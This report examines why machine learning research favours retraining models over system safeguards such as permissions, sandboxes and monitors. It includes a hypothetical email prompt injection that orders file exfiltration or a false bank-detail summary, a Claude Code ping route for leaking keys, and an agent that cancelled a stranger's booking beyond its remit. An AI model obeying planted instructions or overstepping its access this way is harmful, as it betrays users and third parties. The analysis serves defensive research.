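# Why machine learning research favors model-level fixes over system-level safeguards

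## What counts as a model-level fix and what counts as a system-level safeguard

An AI product such as ChatGPT consists of a model, which takes in text and produces more text, and the ordinary software around it. Developers can try to make the product safer by retraining the model, or they can leave the model unchanged and restrict what the surrounding software allows. Machine learning, the field that builds the models, has put a lot of effort into retraining. Computer security developed around restriction, which assumes that some part of the machine will misbehave and limits the damage it can do. Critics say that machine learning researchers favor changing the model for reasons of career, habit and money, and that people would often be safer if more of the work went into the surrounding software. Others argue that the model is often the right thing to change.

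### Models, weights and systems

A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function made up of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, which comes next and needs less computing power, developers show the model examples of the answers they want, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. After that, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

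A trained model only produces output. It can't open a file or send an email itself. It can produce a line of text that requests an email, in a format the developers chose, and a separate program then reads that line and sends the email. Most system-level safeguards for agents operate after the model makes a request and before the program carries it out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses OpenAI's products to show the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A typical system has a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input. It may also have tools, such as a search engine or a mail program, and permissions that determine which files and accounts those tools can reach. Filters block certain text, logs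 record what happened, and sometimes a person has to approve an action or review it later. If the software runs the model in a loop, feeding each tool's result back in as input until the task ends, the system is an AI agent.

### What goes on each side

A model-level fix is a safety measure that changes how the model itself behaves, by altering its training data, training objective or weights. A system-level safeguard is one placed around the model. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers where safety measures can apply: the training data, the learning process and the system. Changes to the first two affect the weights, so both count as model-level.

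Refusal training is probably the most familiar model-level fix. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent, and that this approach becomes brittle when the user obscures that intent. Refusal training can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

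In adversarial training, an attacker searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, the developer adjusts the weights so that those inputs no longer do so, and the two steps repeat. Formally, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimize the maximum of L(θ, a) over all attacks a in a set A, where L measures how badly the model behaves under attack. The method is limited by A, because training only covers attacks that the attacker can find. As Siddiqui and colleagues note, models trained this way often fail against attacks that differ slightly from the ones in training.

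Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. Developers choose a "forget set" of material to erase and a "retain set" to keep, then adjust the weights to remove the first without damaging the second. Traces of the erased material often survive and can come back after further training. Refusal training has a similar limit because it teaches the model to withhold the knowledge but leaves it in the weights. Filtering the training data avoids teaching the material at all, if developers find nearly every document that contains it and the model can't piece it together from harmless ones.

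Most system-level safeguards come from computer security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program of unknown origin. Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. Android, for instance, keeps each app out of other apps' files. Isolation, or sandboxing, confines a program to a closed-off environment. A reference monitor checks every requested action against a written policy before it happens, and works only if no action can bypass it. Information-flow control labels data by trust or secrecy and enforces rules about where that data may go after it has been accessed.

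Monitoring and human approval are also system-level safeguards. Approval is weaker than it sounds, partly because people click through prompts they don't understand and partly because designers ask for approval in the wrong places. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but let the network command ping run without it. A malicious instruction in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through ping's address lookup.

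The system prompt counts as a system-level safeguard because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it works only as far as the model follows it. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, also leaves the weights unchanged. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) still groups it with model-level defenses, which seems right because steering acts inside the model.

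### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

The hardest case to place is the separately trained classifier that many companies use to screen the main model's inputs and outputs for harmful text. Like the main model, it has weights and training data, and it makes mistakes. Siddiqui and colleagues put such filters on the system side. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, do roughly the opposite and list independent supervisory models among the model-level components. In their design, one such model forecasts the consequences of a proposed action, and surrounding software compares the forecast with fixed safety thresholds before the action can go ahead. They also describe the boundary as relative, because a model and its guardrails can together become one component of a larger system.

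From here on, a separately trained classifier counts as a system-level safeguard, even though it is a trained model, because it doesn't change the main model. The operator can replace the classifier, make it stricter or switch it off without retraining, and someone who downloads the main model's weights doesn't get the classifier.

Building a classifier is ordinary machine learning work, with a dataset and an accuracy score, so this rule can count researchers as working on system-level safeguards even if they never think about permissions or isolation. If anything, it makes research look less tilted towards the model than Lu and Bengio's scheme would. It also groups together safeguards that offer very different levels of assurance. A correctly implemented block on outgoing mail stops every message, while a classifier stops most of what resembles its training examples, and attackers can get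 past a model and its guard together, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out.

### An email assistant with a hidden order in its inbox

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages and answer the easy ones. The assistant can read the inbox, open the user's files and send mail. One message from a stranger contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's private files to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an AI agent reads and meant to make the agent act for someone other than its user.

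The attack works because the software pastes the stranger's message next to the user's request, and the model processes everything as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words). Nothing in that stream reliably separates the user's request from the stranger's message. Developers can add markers around the untrusted part, but persistent attackers have found ways past them. If the model then produces a request to forward the files, the mail program forwards them.

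A model-level fix makes that request less likely. The developer could train the model on many messages that contain planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the summary. How much this lowers the risk has to be measured, but even if it works most of the time, the assistant can still open every file and write to any address. A single wording that defeats the training would therefore get the attacker as much data as before. The developer also cannot simply train the model to ignore instructions in email, because much of email consists of instructions. The user may well want an answer sent to an accountant who asks for last year's invoices.

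System-level safeguards address the consequences of a model being misled without making it harder to mislead. The bluntest would be least privilege, which gives the assistant only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarizes mail only needs to read it, so a request to forward files fails because the assistant has no access to them. The user also loses automatic replies. An approval step would restore them, but it would add a stream of confirmation prompts that a busy person may stop reading. A log would help by showing afterwards that the files had left, but it wouldn't bring them back.

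Information-flow control looks like a better fit. The system labels the files as private and the stranger's message as untrusted, and a rule forbids sending private data to an outside address once untrusted text has entered the model's input. But no one can yet trace which parts of a language model's input influenced which parts of its output. The safe assumption is that all of the input influenced all of the output, so each output inherits every label, and the assistant soon can hardly send anything to anyone. The rules are also hard to write, because an assistant gets a new task in plain English every few minutes, whereas an Android app does a fixed set of things and its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats both of these as open research problems.

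Some damage would get past any permission check. The hidden text could ask for a summary that says a supplier has changed its bank details. The assistant reads mail and writes a summary, as the rules permit, and the user pays the wrong account. The defense here depends mostly on the model's own behavior, though a classifier might also spot the trick.

Real incidents tend to involve both the model and the system around it. Lu and Bengio discuss an Australian user who asked an agent whether it could move him up a waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and used this to cancel the place of the person at the front of the queue. One can blame the model for treating a stranger's booking as an obstacle, or the booking service for accepting the request. Across this and several more serious incidents from 2026, they list ten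 kinds of failure, assigning two mainly to the model, five to the system and three to both. These counts come from a handful of cases, most of them from unusual cybersecurity tests, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind occurs.

### Is safety a property of models?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of the critics' case in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts the model never receives. Their main example is phishing, where a criminal sends an email to trick someone into clicking a link. The email might mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page, which the model isn't given, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

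Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards, and about biological weapons, where most of the questions an attacker would ask are general questions about biology. The biology example has held up less well than the other two. They said that the dangerous information was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. By 2025 several developers were adding safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That possibility doesn't refute the point about context, but it makes leaving the model alone riskier.

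Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse should sit mainly outside the model. Some of these defenses are system-level in the sense used here, such as a company monitoring its accounts for abuse. A reviewer who looks at hundreds of queries from one account has far more evidence than a model that has to judge one query at a time. But the defense they consider best against phishing is the recipient's email scanner, which isn't part of the AI product. Their category "outside the model" is therefore broader than "system-level safeguard."

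They also limit the claim more than the title suggests. It is mostly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to prompt injection. The email assistant shows why: the stranger's hidden order does reach the model, so the model has at least some of the information it would need. They allow exceptions even within misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. (They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented.)

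Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, disagreed with the blanket form of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. In a post of May 2, 2024, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, O'Keefe accepted a number of their points but argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thought the choice takes care in each case and that a general rule against either one doesn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on the model useless, and O'Keefe doesn't call it enough, but they disagree about the default. Narayanan and Kapoor would start outside the model and make exceptions, while O'Keefe wouldn't start anywhere in particular. O'Keefe's position seems safer as a general principle, but it is harder to test because almost any division of effort is compatible with it.

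In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe a similar split. Traditional safety engineering assesses a system under the conditions in which people will use it, such as the particular roads, speed limits and weather for a self-driving car. Work on large language models typically considers the model apart from any application.

In November 2026, *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) extended the complaint to the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves and the laws that build on them. The paper uses an international standard's definition of safety, freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and argues that only a whole system, including the people who use it, can be safe in that sense. It defines security more narrowly, as enforcing a policy that its owner wrote. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but whether a society is safe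 from shootings depends on its laws, training and norms. By this standard, current practice "makes the model secure, not the system safe". The fallacy of the title is the belief that a system is safe because its developer has installed a conscience in the most visible component.

Singhal accepts that model-level safeguards are necessary and leaves open how well they work, so the paper doesn't establish which kind of measure protects people better. Singhal also classifies measures differently: this report counts monitoring and restricted tool access as system-level safeguards, but Singhal groups them with measures that only keep the model inside its developer's boundary. The paper's evidence is the text of company policies and statutes, which may not reflect what researchers spend their time on.

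### Evidence or incentive

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes making models more robust as the "dominant viewpoint" among people who work on agent security. Many of them would probably agree, but a count would be better evidence than an impression of the field. We first need to establish whether research leans towards model-level fixes, and by how much.

If research does favor model-level fixes, the cause is still unsettled. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that the belief in safety as a model property persists because it would be convenient if it were true. Companies could test a model and declare it fit for release, researchers could apply the methods they already have, and everyone would know whom to blame when something went wrong. They did not test this claim about incentives. Researchers may instead work on the model because the evidence supports doing so, as it might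 for the false summary in the email example, or for models whose weights anyone can download and run without the original safeguards.

The two explanations predict somewhat different things. If evidence drives the choice, the preference for model-level fixes should be strongest where outside software can't help, and weaker where a simple permission check works better. If incentives drive it, researchers should keep working on the model even for problems like the forwarded files, and their choices should follow what conferences accept and funders pay for. Both could be at work, which would be harder to detect than either alone.

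## How much research goes to each

Nobody seems to have directly counted papers on model-level fixes and system-level safeguards. The closest available count comes from *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, who sorted 69,290 conference papers by subject to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. Their tables also give a rough idea of how many papers try to change the model and how many try to change what surrounds it.

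### What ten conferences published

Conferences in computer science serve much the same purpose as journals in other fields. Researchers submit full papers, and referees reject most of them. Silva collected the main-program papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the ten cover machine learning and AI in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) and account for 76.5% of the papers. Three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and account for 21.1%. The remaining 2.5% come from three conferences on ethics and society. The collection leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports.

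Language models sorted the papers using only titles and abstracts. A cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek put every paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases, because a later stage could remove a wrongly included paper but couldn't recover a missed one. This produced 3,172 candidate safety papers. A second DeepSeek model, given a much longer prompt, then scored how central safety was to each candidate and assigned it one main topic from a list of 19. Silva dropped the papers in which safety was only a side note, which left 2,182.

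Of those papers, 59% are from 2025. The ten conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers that year, up from 34 in 2020.

To check the labels, Silva reran both stages on samples with Gemma 4, an open-weight model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The models agreed less on whether the concern was central enough to keep the paper, at 85% with a kappa of 0.46. They assigned 85% of 363 papers to the same broad topic group, with a kappa of 0.83, which is good. But the comparison below depends on the individual topics within those groups, which this test didn't compare.

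One author also judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original label in 96 cases. None of the 131 concerned a paper's topic, so no person checked the topic labels, which matter most here, and a mistake that both models made would have gone unnoticed.

Silva calls safety research "model-centered", mainly because of the evidence its papers use. Of the safety papers, 93.8% rely on automated metrics (scores that software computes), compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Outside researchers struggle to get data from deployed systems, and only 0.8% of safety papers use it, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Only 0.4% of safety papers audit a system, compared with 4.9% of ethics papers.

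These percentages describe how researchers test their ideas, not what they propose to change. Someone who designs a permission system for an email assistant could also run it against a thousand recorded attacks and report a success rate, and that paper would count towards the 93.8%. The papers' topics are better evidence of what researchers propose.

### A ratio of 3.6 to 1

The table sorts Silva's topics by the distinction between model-level fixes and system-level safeguards. The last column isn't Silva's.

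| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | Neither |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% | Neither |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | Model-level fix |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% | Model-level fix |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% | System-level safeguard |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% | System-level safeguard |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% | System-level safeguard |
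| Twelve other topics | 330 | 15.1% | Neither, or unclear |

More than half of the papers are about interpretability, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs, or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Both focus on the model, but they don't show a preference for model-level fixes, because their findings can support either those fixes or system-level safeguards. A developer who learns of a new attack can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, and an interpretability method can guide retraining or become part of a monitor.

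Alignment training and adversarial robustness together account for 525 papers, or 24% of the total. Safeguards, monitoring and control (ways to use a model safely even if it works against its operators) account for 144, or 6.6%. That is about 3.6 papers on model-level fixes for each paper on system-level safeguards.

It's hard to know how far to trust this because Silva hasn't yet published the definitions of the topic labels. The appendix defines the four classes and gives rules for borderline cases, but the definitions of the 19 topics are in the second model's prompt, which Silva plans to release once a conference or journal accepts the paper. "Alignment training" is fairly safe to treat as model-level. It is the only topic in a group called "Capability Control & Unlearning", so it probably includes papers on unlearning, which are model-level too. "Safeguards" is harder to classify because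 it could cover filters and permission checks, but also training a model to refuse.

If half of the safeguards papers were really about training, the ratio would rise to about 7 to 1. Some of the adversarial robustness papers may propose filters that catch attacks before they reach the model. If all 127 did, which is very unlikely, the ratio would drop to about 1.5 to 1. Model-level papers would still outnumber system-level ones in either case, but the 3.6 could easily be off by a factor of two.

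Many of the 124 safeguards papers are probably about classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, so there could be very few papers on permissions, isolation or information-flow control.

Silva defines safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and classes work on making narrow image classifiers robust as reliability. That work includes many papers on adversarial training, so counting it as safety would probably raise the ratio.

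How much research counts as safety depends on the definition. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broader definition than Silva, including robustness, uncertainty and explanation. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers they call safety, and Silva's first stage put only 27% of these in the safety class, with 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. The two studies agree much more closely on what counts as ethics.

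Silva's files may already contain a better measure. The second model also classified each paper's method as a "training intervention", which changes how a model learns, or an "inference intervention", which changes what happens when it runs. The paper doesn't report those counts. They wouldn't fully separate model-level fixes from system-level safeguards, since steering a model's internal signals also happens while the model runs, but they would depend much less on guesses about what "safeguards" means.

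### The missing security conferences

None of Silva's ten conferences is a security conference. Someone who designs a reference monitor for AI agents might well send the paper to one of the four big security conferences (IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS). A count that leaves these out can show what machine learning conferences publish, but not the makeup of AI safety research as a whole.

Good counts of each kind of research at security conferences are hard to find. Roytburg and Miller include SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, but they divide papers into safety and ethics rather than by the kind of fix. *NDSS 2025 FullStatistics* (NDSS Symposium, 2025) ranks "ML/AI/LLM Security" first among both accepted and rejected papers. This shows that security researchers are working on AI, but the heading could cover a new attack, a new way to train a model or a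 new permission system.

Under USENIX's guidance for its 2027 security conference, every paper in the machine learning area should state a threat model that specifies which parts of the system an attacker could target, "including but not limited to the underlying machine learning algorithm". Papers about robustness to ordinary noise, with no attacker, are out of scope. The guidance suggests that reviewers want authors to think about the whole system, but it doesn't show that the accepted papers protect it.

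*Chasing Shadows* (2025) searched the four big security conferences and leading software engineering conferences for papers from 2023 and 2024 involving language models, and found 72. Going by its list of topics, 24 are about the security of language models and 14 are about the safety of generative AI. Most of the rest use language models for other security jobs, such as finding bugs in ordinary software.

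Even if all 38 of the relevant papers proposed system-level safeguards, adding them to Silva's 144 would only lower the ratio from 3.6 to 2.9. That assumption is far too generous, because some of the papers will be about attacks and others about training. To reach parity, the missing conferences would have to have published 381 papers on system-level safeguards, more than the 265 papers on all subjects that the NDSS Symposium accepted for 2026. The main uncertainty is 2025, which *Chasing Shadows* doesn't cover and which accounts for most of Silva's safety papers. A surge of agent security work that year could have narrowed the gap a lot, though it would have had to be enormous to close it.

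A security conference can publish a lot about AI and still add little to the count of system-level safeguards, partly because many of the papers are about attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the attack and defense papers cited in "systematizations of knowledge", a type of survey that security conferences publish. A broad 2018 survey of security and privacy in machine learning cites 40 attack papers and 22 defense papers, and a 2025 survey of attacks that reconstruct private training data cites 50 and 28. The balance depends heavily on the subject. A 2023 survey of certified robustness (mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input won't alter the output) cites 162 defense papers and only 19 attack papers, but those defenses mostly concern the model itself.

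Defenses for machine learning may also appear mainly at machine learning conferences. *Landseer* (2026) selected 54 works on such defenses. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR published 28 of them, and the four big security conferences published only 7. The selection was not exhaustive, and it may favor machine learning conferences because people looking for these defenses naturally look there first. Still, these counts make it less likely that Silva's corpus misses most of the work on defending models.

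Searches for AI papers also miss relevant security research, because those papers may never mention AI. Operating system researchers have worked on isolation and access control for decades, and a better sandbox protects a computer from a misled email assistant much as it does from any other untrusted program. If we counted all of that work, the lean toward model-level fixes might disappear or even reverse. Counting it makes sense if the question is how well people can protect themselves, but less sense if the question is what AI safety researchers choose to work on.

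### What companies and universities work on

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities. They used keyword searches and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Unlike Silva's, their collection includes preprints and research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites.

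The model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories. Strauss and colleagues found that company research was increasingly concentrated in two of them, alignment and "testing and evaluation". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, so the companies' choice of topics probably influences the field more than their count of 383 papers would suggest.

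Strauss and colleagues describe alignment and testing as "pre-deployment" research and complain that work on deployed products is scarce. Their distinction between research before and after deployment is different from the distinction between model-level fixes and system-level safeguards. Developers design system-level safeguards such as sandboxes and approval steps before release. Testing also happens before release, but by itself it changes neither the model nor the system around it. Companies also make model-level fixes after release, when they retrain their models in response to user feedback.

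Their "post-deployment risks" category fits no better. It covers the effects of AI products on people and society, such as addictiveness, persuasion and flattery. Research showing that a chatbot flatters its users belongs in this category, even though the best remedy may well be a model-level fix, retraining the chatbot. Work on system-level safeguards could fall under several of the eight categories. "Privacy and security", for example, includes adversarial attacks, data poisoning and the theft of model weights, along with any work on protecting the rest of the system.

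The alignment category comes closest to model-level fixes, since Strauss and colleagues use the term for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They also say that alignment research ties safety to the model and not to the product's architecture. Their best evidence is that only four papers in their database address moderation and filtering. Going by their titles, at least two of those four are about moderating what humans produce, one on how Google reviews advertisements and another on toxic posts.

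The four papers Strauss and colleagues counted are 0.3% of their 1,178, whereas Silva's safeguards topic has 5.7% of safety papers. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. Silva's count runs to the end of 2025 and includes far more institutions, and "safeguards" is surely a broader label than "moderation and filtering". Strauss and colleagues also don't report an agreement check like Silva's. Their figure supports the view that leading institutions publish little about filters, but it is a poor basis for a ratio.

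### Counting the methods themselves

Two reviews examined the methods that safety researchers propose. The first, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), covered 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, found by searching two large databases in November 2023. The largest group of papers proposed and tested algorithms, such as classifiers that cope with noisy data, defenses against adversarial attacks, and unlearning methods. Relatively few tested physical systems, such as robots, in the real world.

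The search method explains part of this apparent strong lean towards the model. The search only found papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a paper about access control for AI software might use none of those words. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose contribution applied only to one particular use of AI. This is reasonable in a general review, but it tends to leave out research on system-level safeguards, which often depend on the application. The right permissions for an email assistant, for example, are of little use for a self-driving car.

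*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, extended the collection to 1,780 safety papers, adding preprints and other work from 35 organizations and from individual researchers, up to July 2025. It used a list of 70 specific ways to reduce risk, much finer than Silva's 19 topics. One of the researchers read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels, which nobody else checked. Because a paper can have several labels, the counts below are of labels, not papers.

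Methods that clearly change the model have 281 labels, about 2.3 times the 123 for system-level safeguards. The 281 labels cover adversarial training (131), fine-tuning on human or AI feedback (78), training on altered data (43), unlearning (20) and training on written rules (9). The 123 cover monitoring after deployment (50), detecting adversarial inputs (42), monitoring a model's written reasoning (22), limits on the use of external tools (5) and honeypots, which are traps that reveal bad behavior (4).

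This sum leaves out many training methods that are less closely linked to safety. Learning to handle unfamiliar data has 217 labels, learning human values as a reward has 122, and two kinds of cautious reinforcement learning together have 202. Including these raises the ratio to almost 7 to 1. Also adding borderline items to the other side, such as detecting outliers (59) or hard limits on what an agent can do (41), would lower it to about 3.7 to 1.

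The most informative number may be the 5 labels for limits on tools, the closest thing on the list to least privilege. Adversarial training has 26 times as many. The collection stops in July 2025, when AI agents with access to many tools were still fairly new, so the number has probably grown. But researchers had been warning for years about what agents might do, and few of the papers in this collection proposed restricting their tools.

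### How large the lean is

At machine learning conferences, roughly three or four papers propose a model-level fix for every one that proposes a system-level safeguard, though the evidence is compatible with anything from two to seven. The direction of this imbalance is much more certain than its size, because it holds under two different ways of labeling papers and under most reasonable ways of reassigning the doubtful categories. The imbalance also seems larger for permissions and isolation than for classifiers and monitoring, but this rests on small numbers and one person's labels.

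There is no comparable ratio for the security conferences. None of these counts include what companies build without publishing, which could involve a lot of engineering on filters and access controls. The 3.6 to 1 ratio also doesn't show that researchers have the balance wrong. People publish papers on work they consider new enough, and a well-understood permission check may need very few papers.

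## How security and machine learning researchers have studied attacks on learned systems

One proposed cause of the preference for model-level fixes is the history of two research communities, computer security and machine learning. Researchers in both have spent about twenty years attacking software that learns from data. At first they mostly attacked spam filters and network alarms, and they asked what an attacker wanted and how much effort an attack would take. After 2013 the research shifted to image recognition, and to a mathematical problem in which the model is almost the only thing a defender can change.

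### Spam filters and intrusion detectors

In the early 2000s, many spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the scores in a message and blocks it if the total passes a threshold. Spammers learned to lower the total by padding their messages with words more common in ordinary mail, and engineers then had to rebuild the filter by hand.

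Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated the contest between spammers and filters as a game with costs on both sides. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, because a sales pitch full of unrelated words sells less. If a message scores g above the filter's threshold, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the score by at least g, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The filter's designer can make the same calculation, work out which innocent-looking messages are probably disguised spam, and adjust the filter to catch them.

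Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. Without an attack, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each, it missed all 481, while the filter designed for the attack missed only 93. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. The ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164. These results assume that the filter and the spammer each have all the relevant information about the other, which Dalvi and colleagues thought unlikely in practice. When they repeated the game for many rounds, it never stabilized. Words that disguised spam in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they stopped being signs of spam.

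Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered a spammer who doesn't know how the filter works and can only send messages to a test account to see which arrive. The attack starts with a message that gets through and changes it a few words at a time towards the spam the attacker wants to send, keeping each change that the filter still accepts. Lowd and Meek tested it on two filters trained on 500,000 hand-labeled Hotmail messages. The attack never got started in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other. In more than half of the remaining runs, it found a message that got through and altered the intended spam at most 17% more than necessary.

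The attack needed many test messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median run against the naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and used 261,000 messages. Using the easier filter and a list of 1,000 common words reduced these medians to 12 words and about 10,000 messages. An email provider that noticed 10,000 similar messages arriving at one account could presumably stop the attack without changing the filter.

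In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley (2006) classified attacks on learned systems, using the example of an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. They distinguished attackers who tamper with the training data from those who only probe the finished model, and attackers who need one particular intrusion to succeed from those who would settle for any. They also separated attacks that slip something past the detector from attacks that cause so many errors that it becomes useless. For example, an attacker who gets the detector to block enough legitimate connections may persuade the administrator to switch it off.

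They also calculated how hard it would be to corrupt a simple detector that keeps learning. This detector draws a ball of fixed radius centered on the average of its past data, raises an alarm for anything outside the ball, and retrains on whatever it accepts. Attackers can move the center by repeatedly adding data at the edge of the ball, on the side nearest the intrusion they want it to accept. If the detector starts with N normal data points, moving the center by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) malicious points. With 1,000 normal points at the start, that is at least 1,718 malicious points for one radius and at least 6,389 for two.

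Barreno and colleagues proposed several defenses, which they called speculative. One was a model-level fix called regularization, which penalizes complicated rules during training so that a few odd data points have less influence. Others were system-level safeguards, such as a honeypot or a separate program that looks for clusters of suspicious probes.

By 2010, researchers had proposed many intrusion detectors based on machine learning, but network operators used few of them. In *Outside the Closed World*, published that year, the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is poorly suited to the task. Learning methods are good at finding activity similar to the examples they were trained on, but operators want to catch new kinds of attack. Operators also have to investigate false alarms, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of a million harmless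 connections a day produces 1,000 of them. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose narrow tasks, state the threat model and find out what operators could do with an alarm.

### A cat that becomes guacamole

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make image-recognition networks fail by changing images too slightly for people to notice. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini illustrated this in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* with a photo of a tabby cat. A good network recognized the cat with 88% confidence. After an imperceptible change to the pixels, the network labeled the photo guacamole with 99% confidence.

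The altered cat was a scientific puzzle rather than a practical nuisance like spam, because these networks matched or beat people on some recognition tasks yet failed on pictures that any child could identify. *Security Matters*, a survey by Li, Li and colleagues (2018), lists the questions that followed: why such small changes have such large effects, how to construct them, and how to stop classifiers from making these mistakes. All three are mainly about how neural networks behave, so a researcher can work on them without knowing anything about criminals, email providers or network administrators.

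The attack was also easy for machine learning researchers to carry out. They train a network by calculating the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. To attack the network, they keep the weights fixed, calculate the gradient for the pixels instead, and adjust the pixels to increase the error. As Carlini pointed out, anyone who can train a model this way can attack it. Ordinary compiled software has no gradient to follow, so people have to look for its bugs in other ways.

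As Li and colleagues note, the starting point also changed. Lowd and Meek began with the spam an attacker wanted to deliver and asked how to disguise it while losing as little of its value as possible. The image researchers began with a harmless picture that the network classified correctly and asked how little they had to change to make the network misclassify it, a question that doesn't require an attacker with a purpose.

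### The bounded-perturbation problem

Researchers soon settled on a standard version of the problem. Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the classifier. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here x′ is the altered image, ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make, and p determines how to measure the change. With p = 2, the change is the straight-line distance between the two images, treating each as a point with one coordinate per pixel value. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel value, which has the advantage of not depending on the image's resolution. A common choice is p = ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change.

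The formula is precise, but it is an odd description of what an attacker can do. It allows the attacker to change every pixel in the picture by up to 8 steps, which requires direct access to the digital file. It doesn't allow putting a sticker on a road sign, because a sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 8 steps, even though a driver would still recognize the sign. It also excludes rotating the photo slightly.

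The problem also excludes most system-level safeguards. In its usual form, the attacker knows the model's weights and can try as many altered images as computing time allows. Blocking an account after ten suspicious images would hinder many real attackers, but it wouldn't raise robust accuracy, and neither would a second sensor, a human check or a limit on what the software does with the label. Improving the score requires changing the classifier or, at most, processing the image before it reaches the classifier. Research on this problem therefore favors model-level fixes almost automatically.

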